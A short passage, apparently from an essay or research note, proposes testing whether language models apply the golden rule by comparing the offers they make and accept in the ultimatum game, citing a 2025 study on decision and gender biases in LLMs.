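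A direct test of the golden rule would let a model do something to another party, then reverse the roles and check whether it accepts the same treatment. A short search found no study that does this. The ultimatum game would be a simple place to start. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), models played both proposer and responder with 2 to 10 units to divide, and the researchers repeated each set-up 100 times. They measured the average offer a model made and the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. If a model regularly offered 2 units out of 10 but rejected anything below 4, it would be treating others in a way it doesn't accept for itself, even if it answered questions about fairness well.
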